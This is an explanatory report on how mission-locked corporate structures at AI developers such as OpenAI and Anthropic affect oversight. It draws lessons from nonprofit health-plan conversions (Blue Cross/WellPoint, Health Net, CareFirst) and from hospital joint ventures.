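# How Complex Corporate Structures in Mission-Locked AI Companies Affect Oversight

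## The legal parts of a mission-locked company and the people who oversee it

A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to stop a company's owners or managers from abandoning its stated public purpose. Three developers of artificial intelligence have used one, each in a different form. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs its business under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has had publicly traded shares since November 2026, but a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company still elects most of its board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the number at four of seven directors. Elon Musk's company xAI incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose, according to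 The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. It later gave up that status and merged with the rocket company SpaceX. It changed its name in July 2026, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). SpaceX now has publicly traded shares, and Musk is exploring a merger with Tesla, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge* (2026).

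In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board and the board hires a chief executive. A mission lock adds more legal parts, so checking whether the mission still binds the company may require reading a charter, a trust agreement, the terms of several kinds of shares and contracts with investors, and some of these documents may be private. The added parts may protect the mission, but they may also keep overseers from seeing what they need and give managers room for workarounds, which are lawful steps that weaken a constraint without changing its wording. AI companies are too new for their record alone to show how these structures work in practice. US hospitals, US health plans and Danish foundation-owned companies have a longer record with similar structures.

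### The legal parts

A nonprofit corporation has directors, staff and property like any other corporation, but no shareholders. It may sell things and make a profit, but its directors may not pay that profit out to themselves or to anyone else who controls it. If the nonprofit is a charity, its property is called charitable assets and must keep serving the charity's purpose, whoever manages it. Some nonprofits move their business or assets into for-profit ownership, a transaction called a conversion. If the buyer pays less than the business or assets are worth, the public loses the difference.

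A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so one that needs very large sums may set up a for-profit subsidiary that takes money from investors while the nonprofit keeps control. OpenAI did this in 2019. The subsidiary was a limited liability company (LLC) until 2025, when OpenAI restructured it as a public benefit corporation. The legal form affects what outsiders can read, because a Delaware LLC files only a brief certificate with the state, and its members can keep the operating agreement, which contains the real rules, private. Control of a subsidiary also does not have to match ownership. When the restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft held roughly 27%, but only the Foundation had the right to choose directors.

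A profit cap limits what an investor may receive and sends the excess to a nonprofit. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million under a cap of five times the investment. If the stake would have returned $80 million without the cap, the investor receives $50 million and the nonprofit receives the other $30 million. If it would have returned $40 million, the cap has no effect. The nonprofit therefore benefits from the cap only when the company does extremely well. OpenAI once had such caps. After its restructuring, every shareholder holds regular equity that grows with the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

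A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives this purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors must consider the purpose, but they decide how much weight to give it.

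In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries, so nobody has an obvious claim to complain. Delaware's statute therefore lets the trust's terms name an enforcer. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's trust as the company's outside counsel, write that the enforcers are the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The enforcers do not include the general public, for whose benefit the company is supposed to develop AI.

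The trust gets its power from a special share class, one that carries particular voting or appointment rights, often with no claim on profits. It holds a single Class T share, which elects a majority of the board and pays nothing. An LLC belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Unequal voting rights are no longer unusual. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Founders usually hold the stronger shares and keep control, and it is much more unusual to give a share class to trustees who cannot profit from it.

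### Why nonprofits need someone to watch them

In "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise" (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits exist because some buyers cannot judge what they have paid for, a problem he called contract failure. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) still describes this as the leading economic theory of nonprofits. A donor who pays a relief charity to feed a stranger abroad never sees the meal. A family choosing a nursing home for a confused parent may never learn how the staff behave at night. A firm with owners could skimp on such customers, and the owners would keep the savings. Nonprofits may not pay profits to the people who control them, a rule Hansmann named the nondistribution constraint. Managers can still cheat, but they have much less to gain by it, which gives the donor or the family a reason to choose the nonprofit.

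A promise to develop a powerful technology for everyone's benefit fits Hansmann's description fairly well, since the public has no way to inspect the work. But the ban on distributing profit applies only to the nonprofit itself. Once the business is in a subsidiary with outside investors, profit can lawfully go to those investors through their shares, and the public has less reason for trust as the investors' portion grows. The public then relies on the nonprofit's control over the subsidiary, and therefore on the few people who exercise that control.

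Evelyn Brody doubted that the ban achieved so much even in a pure nonprofit. Economists call shareholders principals and the managers who work for them agents. In *Agents Without Principals*, Brody (1996) pointed out that a nonprofit has agents but no principals. Its managers decide which aims to pursue and how, without having to account to shareholders. With nobody pressing for profit, they can let costs rise or spend money on activities that patrons would have refused to fund if they could have seen them. Brody thought this might cost patrons more than the profits an owner would have taken. This is not a case for having owners, because she also observed that shareholders in most of the business world had long since lost effective control to managers, and that the two kinds of organisation had come to behave much alike.

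Data on hospital boards fit that picture, at least for incentives. According to *Control Without Ownership*, a study of hospital governance, the median independent director of a for-profit hospital system earns $270,000 a year and holds $594,000 of its equity. Nonprofit directors are typically unpaid and hold no stake, so they have a much weaker financial incentive to make sure managers do their job. The study doesn't settle whether nonprofit boards are a sensible response to a harder task, which includes raising funds and pursuing goals that are hard to measure, or are inefficient because they face no pressure from shareholders. In a mission-locked company, a director without shares has less reason to watch the managers but also less reason to put profit ahead of the mission. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it tries to insulate its trustees from any financial interest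 in the company for the second reason.

Scholars still disagree about how much to trust this legal form. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits, and criticizes Hansmann's followers for comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. Hwang and Lund are more hopeful and think a commitment to purpose can substitute for shareholder control. It may, but only while the people inside the company remain committed to the purpose, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are without some way to check.

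### Who may look, and what they may do

An overseer is anyone with a formal role in holding the company to its purpose. The board of directors is the overseer closest to the business. Directors approve major decisions, hire and dismiss the chief executive, and have a legal right to almost any company record they need for the job. In practice they mostly read what managers prepare for them, and they can't ask for documents they don't know exist. At some companies, the same people direct both the controlling body and the company it controls. Information then passes easily between the two, but the controlling body is a poor check on the company. OpenAI says its overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two of the Foundation's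 directors therefore sit on the company's board only as observers, without a vote.

Anthropic's trustees have access to less information than its directors do. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose and that they get advance notice of certain major steps by the board. The company may refuse a request in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when the trouble and expense would clearly exceed the benefit. The trustees can use what they learn to decide which directors to elect or remove, but they do not run the company or vote on ordinary shareholder business.

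A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, represents the public's interest in charitable assets. This officer can demand documents from a charity, review a planned conversion, sue to stop it, or allow it on conditions. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, both reviewed its restructuring. California's attorney general obtained a signed agreement that, among other terms, lets a committee of the nonprofit halt the release of an AI model. An attorney general's powers in these cases depend on charitable assets, so they are much weaker over a company such as Anthropic, which began as a for-profit.

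The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, can revoke a charity's tax exemption and impose penalty taxes on insiders who take excessive benefits. Most sizable charities must file a Form 990 with the agency each year and show it to anyone who asks. The form covers income and spending, the pay of top officers, dealings with insiders, and related organisations. The charity must also report significant changes to its own governing documents, but this requirement doesn't cover contracts signed by its subsidiary. The form can arrive most of a year after the period it describes.

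The securities regulator, which in the United States is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees the sale of shares. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe its business, risks and share classes in a registration statement and keep reporting afterwards. SEC staff review these disclosures but do not judge the quality of the company's governance. Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged the accuracy of the prospectus. A company that raises money privately, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did for years, has to disclose very little.

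Shareholders vote on directors and major changes, can ask to inspect the company's books if they have a proper reason, and can sue directors on the company's behalf. In a Delaware PBC, only shareholders who own enough stock can sue over the balancing duty. Shareholders' votes may have little effect. Buyers of Anthropic's public shares will together hold 49.9% of the general vote, but the company warned them, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any matter "regardless of how they vote".

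Courts have the strongest tools. A judge can order people to hand over documents and testify under oath, cancel a transaction, and in some cases remove a director. But a court can act only if someone brings a case, and that person needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim.

### Why usually only the attorney general can sue

When the directors of an ordinary company waste its money, the shareholders bear the loss and can sue. When the directors of a charity do the same, the loss falls on the public at large, and no one member of the public loses more than another. If a shared loss like that were enough to sue, anyone with a grudge could force a charity to spend its donations on lawyers. The common law therefore gave the claim to one public officer, the attorney general. States make exceptions for a charity's own directors, who can usually sue, and some courts will hear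 a person with a special interest in the charity's work. Employees and customers generally cannot sue over the charity's assets, and in most cases neither can donors.

Fortune (2025) reported that former OpenAI employees and several other charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's planned restructuring. The petitioners could supply arguments and evidence, but the two attorneys general would decide whether to act on them.

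Under this rule, a breach may go unchallenged because one office did not notice it or had too few lawyers to pursue it. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* rejects the obvious remedy of giving more people standing to sue. It proposes instead that nonprofits or their founders hire independent monitors with a contractual right to enforce the charter in court, and it relies on competition among monitors to keep them honest. It is not clear that this would work, since the people choosing the monitor may well be the people it has to watch, and they might prefer a lenient one. Anthropic's arrangement partly resembles the proposal, because private parties have a right by agreement to enforce the trust. Those parties are the company and its larger stockholders, who have their own money at stake.

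### Three causes of opacity

Opacity is an overseer's inability to find out, with reasonable effort and expense, what it needs to know. People usually blame structural complexity, which is the number of linked entities, share classes, governing documents and decision routes that someone must read together to know who can do what. Non-disclosure, which means keeping a governing document or fact from an overseer, can also cause opacity, however simple the structure is. So can discretion, which is the freedom to decide what a vague standard such as "benefit of humanity" requires.

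An invented case helps to tell them apart. A charity has developed a cheap test for contaminated well water. It sells the test through a subsidiary and promises that half of the subsidiary's profit will pay for free tests in poor villages. Three documents carry the promise:

- The charity's charter, a public record, entitles the charity to half of the subsidiary's net profit.
- The subsidiary's operating agreement, which all its investors can read, defines net profit as the figure calculated under the financing agreement.
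- The financing agreement, which only the managers and the largest investor have, sets out the calculation: sales minus costs.

In the first year, sales are $100 million and costs are $60 million, so net profit is $40 million and the charity gets half, $20 million. The managers and the largest investor then amend the financing agreement so that a new licence fee, paid to that investor and set at 30% of sales, counts as a cost. Sales and other costs stay the same. The investor collects $30 million before anyone divides the profit. The charity is still entitled to half of net profit, but net profit falls to $10 million, so the charity gets $5 million.

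People outside the deal have little reason to notice that the meaning of "profit" now depends on the financing agreement. An attorney general who checks the charter will find it unchanged. The charity truthfully reports on its Form 990 that its governing documents haven't changed, and the smaller payment, which appears on the form months later, looks like the result of a bad year. The other investors have the same operating agreement as before. The charity's directors could insist on seeing the financing agreement, but only if they knew that it affected the definition of "profit".

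If all three documents were public, complexity would be the only obstacle, and a patient reader could find the fee with a few hours of a lawyer's time. If the whole promise were in one short private contract, the structure would be simple, but the attorney general would know no more than before, this time purely because of non-disclosure. If a single public sentence obliged the subsidiary to pay the charity "a fair share", the obligation would be simple and fully disclosed, but nobody could show that $5 million is a breach, because the managers would have the discretion to decide what is fair.

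In the original version, complexity and non-disclosure together let the managers change the meaning of the promise privately. The promise depended on both charters, which were public, and contracts, which were private, and the definition of profit was in a contract. If it had been in the charter, the same disclosure rule would have exposed the amendment.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post written shortly before the company filed to go public, loops (2026) worked out from the charter who elected each director. The trust agreement and the investors' rights agreement were not public. loops found nothing in the charter that would let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues had described one, a vote by a supermajority of stockholders, but had not given the percentage. They also described a safeguard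 against the well-water manoeuvre. The charter, the trust agreement and the key contracts between the trust and the company share a single set of amendment procedures, so nobody should be able to weaken the trust through whichever document is easiest to change. These procedures do not give outsiders access to any more of the documents.

Publication also has limits. Even after the prospectus came out, Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for the board to decide day-to-day questions, such as whether to release a dangerous model.

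### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to a hospital chain, an AI company or a Danish foundation.

1. What did the company promise? The wording at the time is what counts, together with the document that held it and the people who could change it.
2. What could each overseer see? A right to ask for a document is worth less than a copy of it, and a right to ask is worth nothing to someone who does not know that the document exists.
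3. What did the overseers miss, and how did it come out? A fact that surfaced in a routine filing suggests that the system worked, if slowly. One that took a leak or a lawsuit suggests that it did not.
4. Would a simpler structure with the same disclosure rules have prevented it? For the well-water charity the answer depends on the kind of simplicity: yes, if the definition of profit had moved into the public charter, and no, if everything had moved into the private contract.

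## Blue Cross of California and the move of a charity's business into a for-profit subsidiary

OpenAI's pairing of a nonprofit parent with a for-profit subsidiary has a precedent in American health insurance. In the early 1990s, Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary and sold part of that subsidiary to the public. Blue Cross argued that it had not converted to a for-profit, because the nonprofit still existed, and therefore owed no payment to charity. The state accepted this argument at first, then spent almost three years undoing the result.

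Doctors and hospitals founded the Blue Cross plans in the 1930s under charitable charters. According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, the early plans got tax breaks and other favours in return for insuring anyone who applied, sick or well, at the same price for everyone in the area. Commercial insurers later competed for the healthiest customers, and the Blue Cross plans came to behave much like them.

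California required a nonprofit health plan to promise in its articles of incorporation that, if it ever became a for-profit company, it would give an amount equal to the total value of its assets to the kind of charitable purpose it had served. *Regulatory Agency Action*, a 1994 digest in the California Regulatory Law Reporter, describes the procedure. The plan applied to the state's Department of Corporations, which set the payment by valuing the company. The promise was clear and public, but people could still dispute whether a conversion had happened and what the company was worth.

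### A "restructuring"

In 1991, Blue Cross presented the department with a plan to put 90% of its assets into a new company, WellPoint Health Networks, and called this a restructuring. Judith Bell, who co-directed the West Coast office of the campaign group Consumers Union, explained the theory behind the plan in The American Prospect in 1996. The law supposedly applied only when an entire nonprofit corporation became a for-profit business, and Blue Cross would continue to exist as a nonprofit.

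The nonprofit now owned shares in a company that owned its insurance business, instead of owning the business directly. On paper it was no poorer, and it kept its charter and tax exemption. But the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Stock Sale May Raise $400 Million* (1992) shows how little activity remained in the parent. WellPoint took all the managed-care plans, which had 2.1 million members and about $2 billion a year in revenue. The parent kept a contract to process Medicare claims, which had little effect on profits, and coverage for about 300,000 other people, much of it charitable, which brought in about $400 million in premiums.

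The parent also kept control. Each of its 80 million WellPoint shares carried ten votes, while the public could buy at most 17.25 million shares with one vote each, so Blue Cross had 98% of the votes. In practice, Blue Cross's managers cast those votes. Leonard Schaeffer, the chairman of Blue Cross, also became chairman and chief executive of WellPoint. Five of the other eight WellPoint directors were senior Blue Cross executives, although Schaeffer was the only person due to sit on both boards.

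The nonprofit held a very large block of WellPoint shares, and the people who voted those shares also ran WellPoint. New customers, new staff and future profits would all go to WellPoint. None of that growth would pay for anyone's care unless the nonprofit sold shares or collected dividends and spent the money on its mission. The promise in the articles had not changed, but as Blue Cross read it, the event that would trigger it had not occurred.

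The department knew all this. It negotiated for more than a year and won some changes. For instance, Blue Cross dropped a stock option plan for its managers, although they could still buy shares in the public sale. Commissioner Tom Sayles then approved the overall plan in December 1992. The public learned how much of the charity was moving only just before the sale, when the company filed papers for investors with the Securities and Exchange Commission. These showed that the subsidiary was much bigger than outsiders had thought that summer.

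### From $100 million to $3 billion

In January 1993 the sale of nearly 20% of WellPoint raised $517 million. At that price the remaining 80% was worth about $2 billion. In August Blue Cross agreed to give $5 million a year to charity for 20 years, a total of $100 million. Phil Isenberg, chair of the State Assembly's Judiciary Committee, had negotiated the commitment.

The department later valued Blue Cross's remaining shares at $2.5 billion. Private foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, so a foundation with $2.5 billion would have to spend at least $125 million a year, with no end date. Blue Cross was offering $5 million a year until 2013, one twenty-fifth of that amount.

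Gary Mendoza, who had replaced Sayles as commissioner, reopened the matter the same month. Sayles had approved the same transaction before it had a stock-market price, but Mendoza interpreted the law the opposite way. As the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Says It Will Donate $100 Million* (1994) reported, the state argued that an organisation that was still tax-exempt owed Californians the total value of its assets, including the 80% stake. In May 1994 Blue Cross offered 22.5% of its stake, worth about $560 million at the department's valuation, and $100 million in cash for health charities that year. In September, three days after Consumers Union and 24 other groups petitioned the department, it promised $2.1 billion.

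By then the parties were also arguing about who would control the money. Blue Cross wanted its own directors to run the new foundation, under a section of the tax code that permits political spending and has looser rules on conflicts of interest. At a public hearing that December, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Foundation Proposal Wins Support* (1994), critics asked for safeguards to stop the foundation from passing money back to WellPoint. Even after three years of official scrutiny, Consumers Union complained that nobody had adequately verified what percentage of Blue Cross's assets had gone into WellPoint.

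In September 1995 Mendoza approved a plan for two charities with a combined $3.3 billion or so, but the plan depended on a merger between WellPoint and a rival, Health Systems International. The merger collapsed in December. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*, people close to the talks blamed a clash between the two chief executives, with disputes over management roles and senior pay. Mendoza insisted that Blue Cross still owed the money and told it to find another way to pay.

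WellPoint's shareholders approved the final version in May 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996) put the contribution at $3 billion. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) gives over $3.2 billion in cash and shares, and describes it as all of Blue Cross's assets. The contribution went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Blue Cross of California had created WellPoint, and its survival as the parent had been the whole argument against a payment. In 1996, according to a Justice Department legal document, it became an indirect, wholly owned subsidiary of WellPoint.

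WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, told Governing that the charities "were the beneficiaries of our good performance". He was partly right, because the nonprofit had kept 80% of the shares and the charitable stake grew with the company during the dispute. But under the $100 million deal, that growth would have stayed with a parent whose executives were running WellPoint. The final sum may still have been low. In 1995 the Blue Cross directors turned down a $4.8 billion offer for WellPoint from another insurer, Blue Shield of California, and 80% of that would have been $3.84 billion. However, one rejected offer is weak evidence of what a proper auction would have raised.

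The outcome also depended partly on luck. *Governing* attributes much of it to WellPoint's political mistakes, which included insulting Isenberg and annoying the governor, Pete Wilson. Without those mistakes, WellPoint might have kept the deal that Sayles approved.

A simpler structure would have helped. If Blue Cross had sold shares in itself, it could hardly have denied that it was converting, and the duty to pay would have applied from the first day. The subsidiary hid fairly little from the regulator, but it gave Blue Cross a legal argument that one commissioner accepted and the next rejected. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri similarly put about 80% of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, and regulators there also approved the move and later reconsidered. The insurer sued them and lost, and a settlement gave a health foundation shares that were worth about $400 million when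 Governing wrote. California has since closed this gap with a statute, reposted by Make It Right, under which a nonprofit health plan also needs approval to restructure.

### What is a health plan worth?

Once it is settled that a conversion has happened, the price must still be set. California had trouble setting prices long before WellPoint, in deals involving health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which charge members a flat fee and provide care through particular doctors and hospitals. These deals had no surviving parent organisation.

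An HMO owns few things that an appraiser can walk around and count. A buyer pays mainly for its name, its contracts with doctors, its list of members and the profit these will bring. Bell reported that regulators sometimes valued only the tangible property, and that most valuations used neither competing bids nor stock-market values. A nonprofit has no share price to compare with the appraisal. The people who knew most about its prospects were its managers, and in many of these deals the managers were also the buyers, so they gained from every dollar the appraiser left out. Bell gave these examples:

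| Health plan | Value at conversion | Later market value | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | $360,000 (1984) | $45 million, less than a year later | 125 times |
| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 (1984) | $20 million (1986) | 200 times |
| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million (1985) | $40 million (1986) | 10 times |
| Family Health Plan (FHP) | $38 million | $135 million, two years later | 3.6 times |

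Bell was campaigning for tougher rules, and a later market value may exceed a fair price at conversion because the company has grown or new investors have added cash. FHP is the least dramatic case in the table. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire* gives its price more exactly as $38.6 million, and reports that the attorney general went to court in 1985 because the figure was much too low. The conversion went through anyway. Against a market value of $135 million, the apparent loss to charity is $96.4 million. On assumptions generous to the buyers, that investors had added $20 million in cash and the business itself had grown by half in two years, subtracting the cash and dividing by 1.5 puts FHP's value at conversion at about $77 million. Charity would still have received only half of what it should have. For PacifiCare, no plausible rate of growth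 explains a 125-fold rise in under a year.

Health Net's managers tried something similar in March 1991, when they filed a plan with the Department of Corporations to buy the HMO for $108 million. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had calculated that value under the department's guidelines. Health Net had earned $42.6 million the year before, so the price was about two and a half years' profit. Only $15 million would go to charity at once. Health Net would pay the rest over 15 years out of its own cash, so the charity was in effect lending the managers the money to buy its assets. The managers would put in $1.5 million of their own, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*.

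Anyone could read the plan at the department, but Health Net had not announced it, so hardly anyone knew to look. Details surfaced in late May. Within weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), one outside bidder had offered $200 million and the hospital company Humana had offered a similar amount. Health Net's board rejected both bids, but they had made the $108 million valuation impossible to defend. The department refused to accept it, and the charity ended up with $300 million in cash and 80% of the new company's equity. Bell estimated that the charity's assets were worth $800 million to $900 million by 1996.

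Thirty-three executives bought the other 20% for $1.5 million. By April 1996 those shares were worth about $315 million, or 210 times what they had paid. Roger Greaves, Health Net's chairman, had paid $300,000 for shares that were then worth $31 million. The executives had taken a risk, because Health Net was heavily in debt to the charity and their shares would have been worthless if it had failed, but few investments of that kind return so much. The deal improved on PacifiCare's and FHP's because the charity now held shares too. If an appraiser sets the price too low, a charity that keeps most of the shares recovers most of the difference when the market corrects the mistake, while one that takes only cash never recovers it. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring raised the same choice between cash and shares, and the same doubt about the right price.

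### CareFirst, where the regulator looked behind the price

WellPoint was the buyer in 2001, when it agreed to pay $1.3 billion for CareFirst, the nonprofit parent of Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. CareFirst openly called the deal a conversion and intended the proceeds for charitable foundations. Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, rejected the deal in March 2003. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) explained the reasons in a report, after taking more than 100 hours of testimony, reviewing more than 85,000 pages of documents and commissioning ten expert reports.

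CareFirst had held an auction between WellPoint and a Virginia insurer, Trigon. CareFirst's board did not obtain a valuation beforehand, so it could not judge whether the bids were good. Trigon's first offer was higher. CareFirst's side told WellPoint that its price was too low, and WellPoint raised it to match Trigon's. Nobody asked Trigon to go higher. Trigon had been prepared to offer more, but it had the impression that CareFirst cared more about seats on the merged company's board, so it offered those instead. The final price was therefore the same as Trigon's opening bid. Larsen concluded that CareFirst had wanted a tie on price so that it could choose the winner on other grounds.

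Executive pay was another of the grounds. The original deal gave top executives $33 million, including $9 million for the chief executive, William Jews, according to California Healthline's *Maryland Legislators OK ‘Strict Conditions’ for Carefirst/WellPoint Deal*. Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003) later reported the commissioner's finding that executives would have made a total of $119 million from the merger. When public anger and a new state law forced the two companies to cut the package, WellPoint added the package's full value to the purchase price, raising the price by $70 million to $1.37 billion. The executives had therefore been bargaining for money that would otherwise have gone to the foundations. The revised deal still contained retention bonuses, which Larsen found illegal.

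The board did not see much of this clearly. A follow-up report by the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) collects the findings. Jews told the directors that a deal with Trigon would cost 2,000 jobs, a figure that the company's own staff analysis did not support. A lawyer who had earlier represented Jews in pay negotiations with the company took part in the merger talks at CareFirst's expense and without the board's knowledge. The investment bank that ran the auction also advised the board that the price was fair, and most of its $13 million fee depended on the sale going through. Any director who read the bank's terms could have seen this last conflict, but the board seems not to have considered it.

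Independent valuations put CareFirst at $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, according to the Maryland General Assembly, which makes the shortfall at least $330 million. William Jews had testified that CareFirst was relying on the regulator to decide its fair value. Larsen answered that a regulator can check whether a price is too low but can't find out what a determined buyer would have paid. By 2003 it was probably too late to find out, since another insurer had bought Trigon.

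WellPoint did not appeal. Maryland's legislature banned any conversion for five years and arranged to replace CareFirst's 12 Maryland directors, but the District of Columbia's insurance commissioner then ordered the company to ignore the Maryland law. Having three jurisdictions over one company made it harder to govern but had little to do with the faults in the sale. A single corporation in a single state could have run the same auction with the same bonuses. Larsen found the faults because he could question the losing bidder under oath, read the board's minutes and require CareFirst to prove its case.

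### Whether the insurers needed the capital

All three insurers said that they had to become for-profit to raise money. A nonprofit can borrow and save its surpluses, but an insurer with no shares to sell may struggle to rebuild its reserves after a bad year. Greaves had the best case, because Health Net had lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988, which used up two-thirds of its cash reserves, and it had nobody to turn to for more. Thin margins also made saving slow. Governing reported that the Blue Cross plans as a group made a profit of 0.8% in 1999, against 2.5% for those with publicly traded shares.

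The insurers' own accounts weaken the argument. Health Net's profit in 1990 alone would have replaced most of what it had lost. Blue Cross of California went from a loss of $155 million in 1987 to a profit of $201 million in the first nine months of 1992, before it had sold any shares. CareFirst had a reserve of almost $800 million, according to a study reported in KFF Health News' *CareFirst's Plan To Convert to For-Profit Status*. Its consultants forecast a shortage of capital, but most of the money was for buying other insurers, and by its own investment bank's figures, it could pay for everything else. CareFirst decided that it needed to make acquisitions and proposed selling itself as the solution. Community Catalyst's *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003) notes that Larsen was never persuaded that raising money for future mergers was in the public interest.

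An insurer's need for capital can justify selling shares, but it doesn't justify underpaying the charity for the business it had built, because new investors can supply capital whether a foundation or the managers own the existing shares. WellPoint's later history supports this. It handed over about $3 billion and still became the country's fourth-largest health insurer, and its share price had tripled by the time of Governing's article.

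## Hospital joint ventures and sales, where control on paper met practice

The disputes over health plans were mostly about what a charity was owed when it gave up its business. Hospital deals often left the charity with an arrangement to monitor for years. Some nonprofits kept a share in the hospital and a say in running it, while others sold it and relied on the buyer's promises.

Nonprofit hospitals wanted capital and enough size to bargain with managed-care insurers. *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997), a study by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), cites national surveys that counted 192 conversions among more than 5,000 nonprofit hospitals between 1990 and 1996, including more than 60 in 1996. Most were outright sales. In a joint venture, the nonprofit put its hospital into a company shared with a for-profit chain, usually in return for cash and part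 ownership. Under an 80/20 arrangement, for example, it received cash for 80% of the hospital's value and kept a 20% stake. Columbia/HCA, the largest chain, was the most active partner.

### What the investigators could not get

GAO examined 14 conversions in six states, three of them joint ventures. It asked for the contracts, the valuations and proof of how much money each deal had produced. In most cases neither the nonprofit nor the chain would provide a complete contract, and officials said confidentiality agreements prevented it. Six hospitals would not disclose their valuations. Local residents generally knew less than GAO did, since nine of the 14 hospitals held no hearing or public forum before converting. The Virginia attorney general's office told GAO it had reviewed all three Virginia deals in the study, but would not disclose exactly what it had reviewed or concluded.

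In one deal GAO studied, the Arlington Hospital in Virginia formed a venture with Columbia/HCA, which contributed three hospitals instead of cash. The parties agreed that Arlington's hospital was worth more than the other three together, and Arlington received $8 million to make up the difference. Hospital officials refused to say what value they had put on Columbia/HCA's hospitals, so nobody outside the deal could judge whether $8 million was enough. GAO picked its cases by judgment and did not try to work out whether the prices were fair, so its study can't show how often secrecy concealed a bad deal.

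In South Carolina, the Hilton Head Island Foundation kept a 20% stake in its hospital's venture with another chain, Tenet. The stake entitled the foundation to a fifth of the profits, but it could not get the venture to distribute them. Partly for that reason, the foundation had given up the stake by May 1997.

In all three ventures, some of the charity's directors also sat on the venture's board. GAO was concerned that this gave them a stake in protecting the for-profit hospital's interests. The foundations replied that they had made no grants in support of the new hospitals. But after Goodlark Regional Medical Center in Tennessee sold itself to Columbia/HCA, a for-profit chain, the foundation that received the proceeds did agree to buy a nuclear lab for the hospital. The state's attorney general found a conflict of interest and prohibited the purchase.

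Twelve of the 14 hospitals had also negotiated promises, such as keeping an emergency room open or maintaining charity care, which is free or reduced-price treatment for people who cannot pay. In almost every case, the parties relied on the new for-profit hospital's own board to check that the hospital kept these promises. GAO noted that this board was also responsible for profits and might save money by cutting services that the contract protected.

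### The tax authority's two model hospitals

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also cared who controlled a joint venture, because a charity keeps its exemption from income tax only if it operates primarily for charitable purposes. A charity that has put its entire hospital into a shared company has hardly any other activities, so the IRS treats the company's activities as the charity's own. If the company mainly serves the for-profit partner, the charity no longer qualifies for the exemption.

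In March 1998 the IRS explained how it would apply this rule to two hypothetical hospital charities in *Rev. Rul. 98-15*, a revenue ruling (a published interpretation of how tax law applies to a given set of facts). Each charity contributed everything it owned to a company shared with a hospital chain, received a stake equal in value to its contribution, and planned to spend its share of the profits on grants. The IRS concluded that only the first would keep its tax exemption.

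| | Keeps its exemption | Loses its exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the company's board | Three for the charity, two for the chain | Three each |
| Purpose in the governing documents | Community health, which overrides profit | Owning and running health facilities |
| Day-to-day manager | An unrelated company | A subsidiary of the chain |
| Renewal of the manager's five-year contract | By mutual consent | At the manager's discretion |
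| Top executives | The board approves them | The charity agrees in advance to two people who used to work for the chain |
| Contracts that need board approval | All above a fixed yearly amount | Only unusually large ones |

The second charity could block decisions, but it needed the vote of at least one director chosen by the chain to approve anything, such as opening a clinic in a neglected part of town. The documents imposed no duty to the community, so the hospital could also turn away people too poor to pay.

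The IRS also noted that the second charity's board members would learn about the hospital mainly from its chief executives, who had worked for the chain. These directors could legally reject a budget, but they would be judging it on figures from people with ties to the chain. The first charity's directors would also depend on managers, as nearly all boards do, but those managers did not belong to the chain, and the directors could outvote the chain if they disliked what the managers reported.

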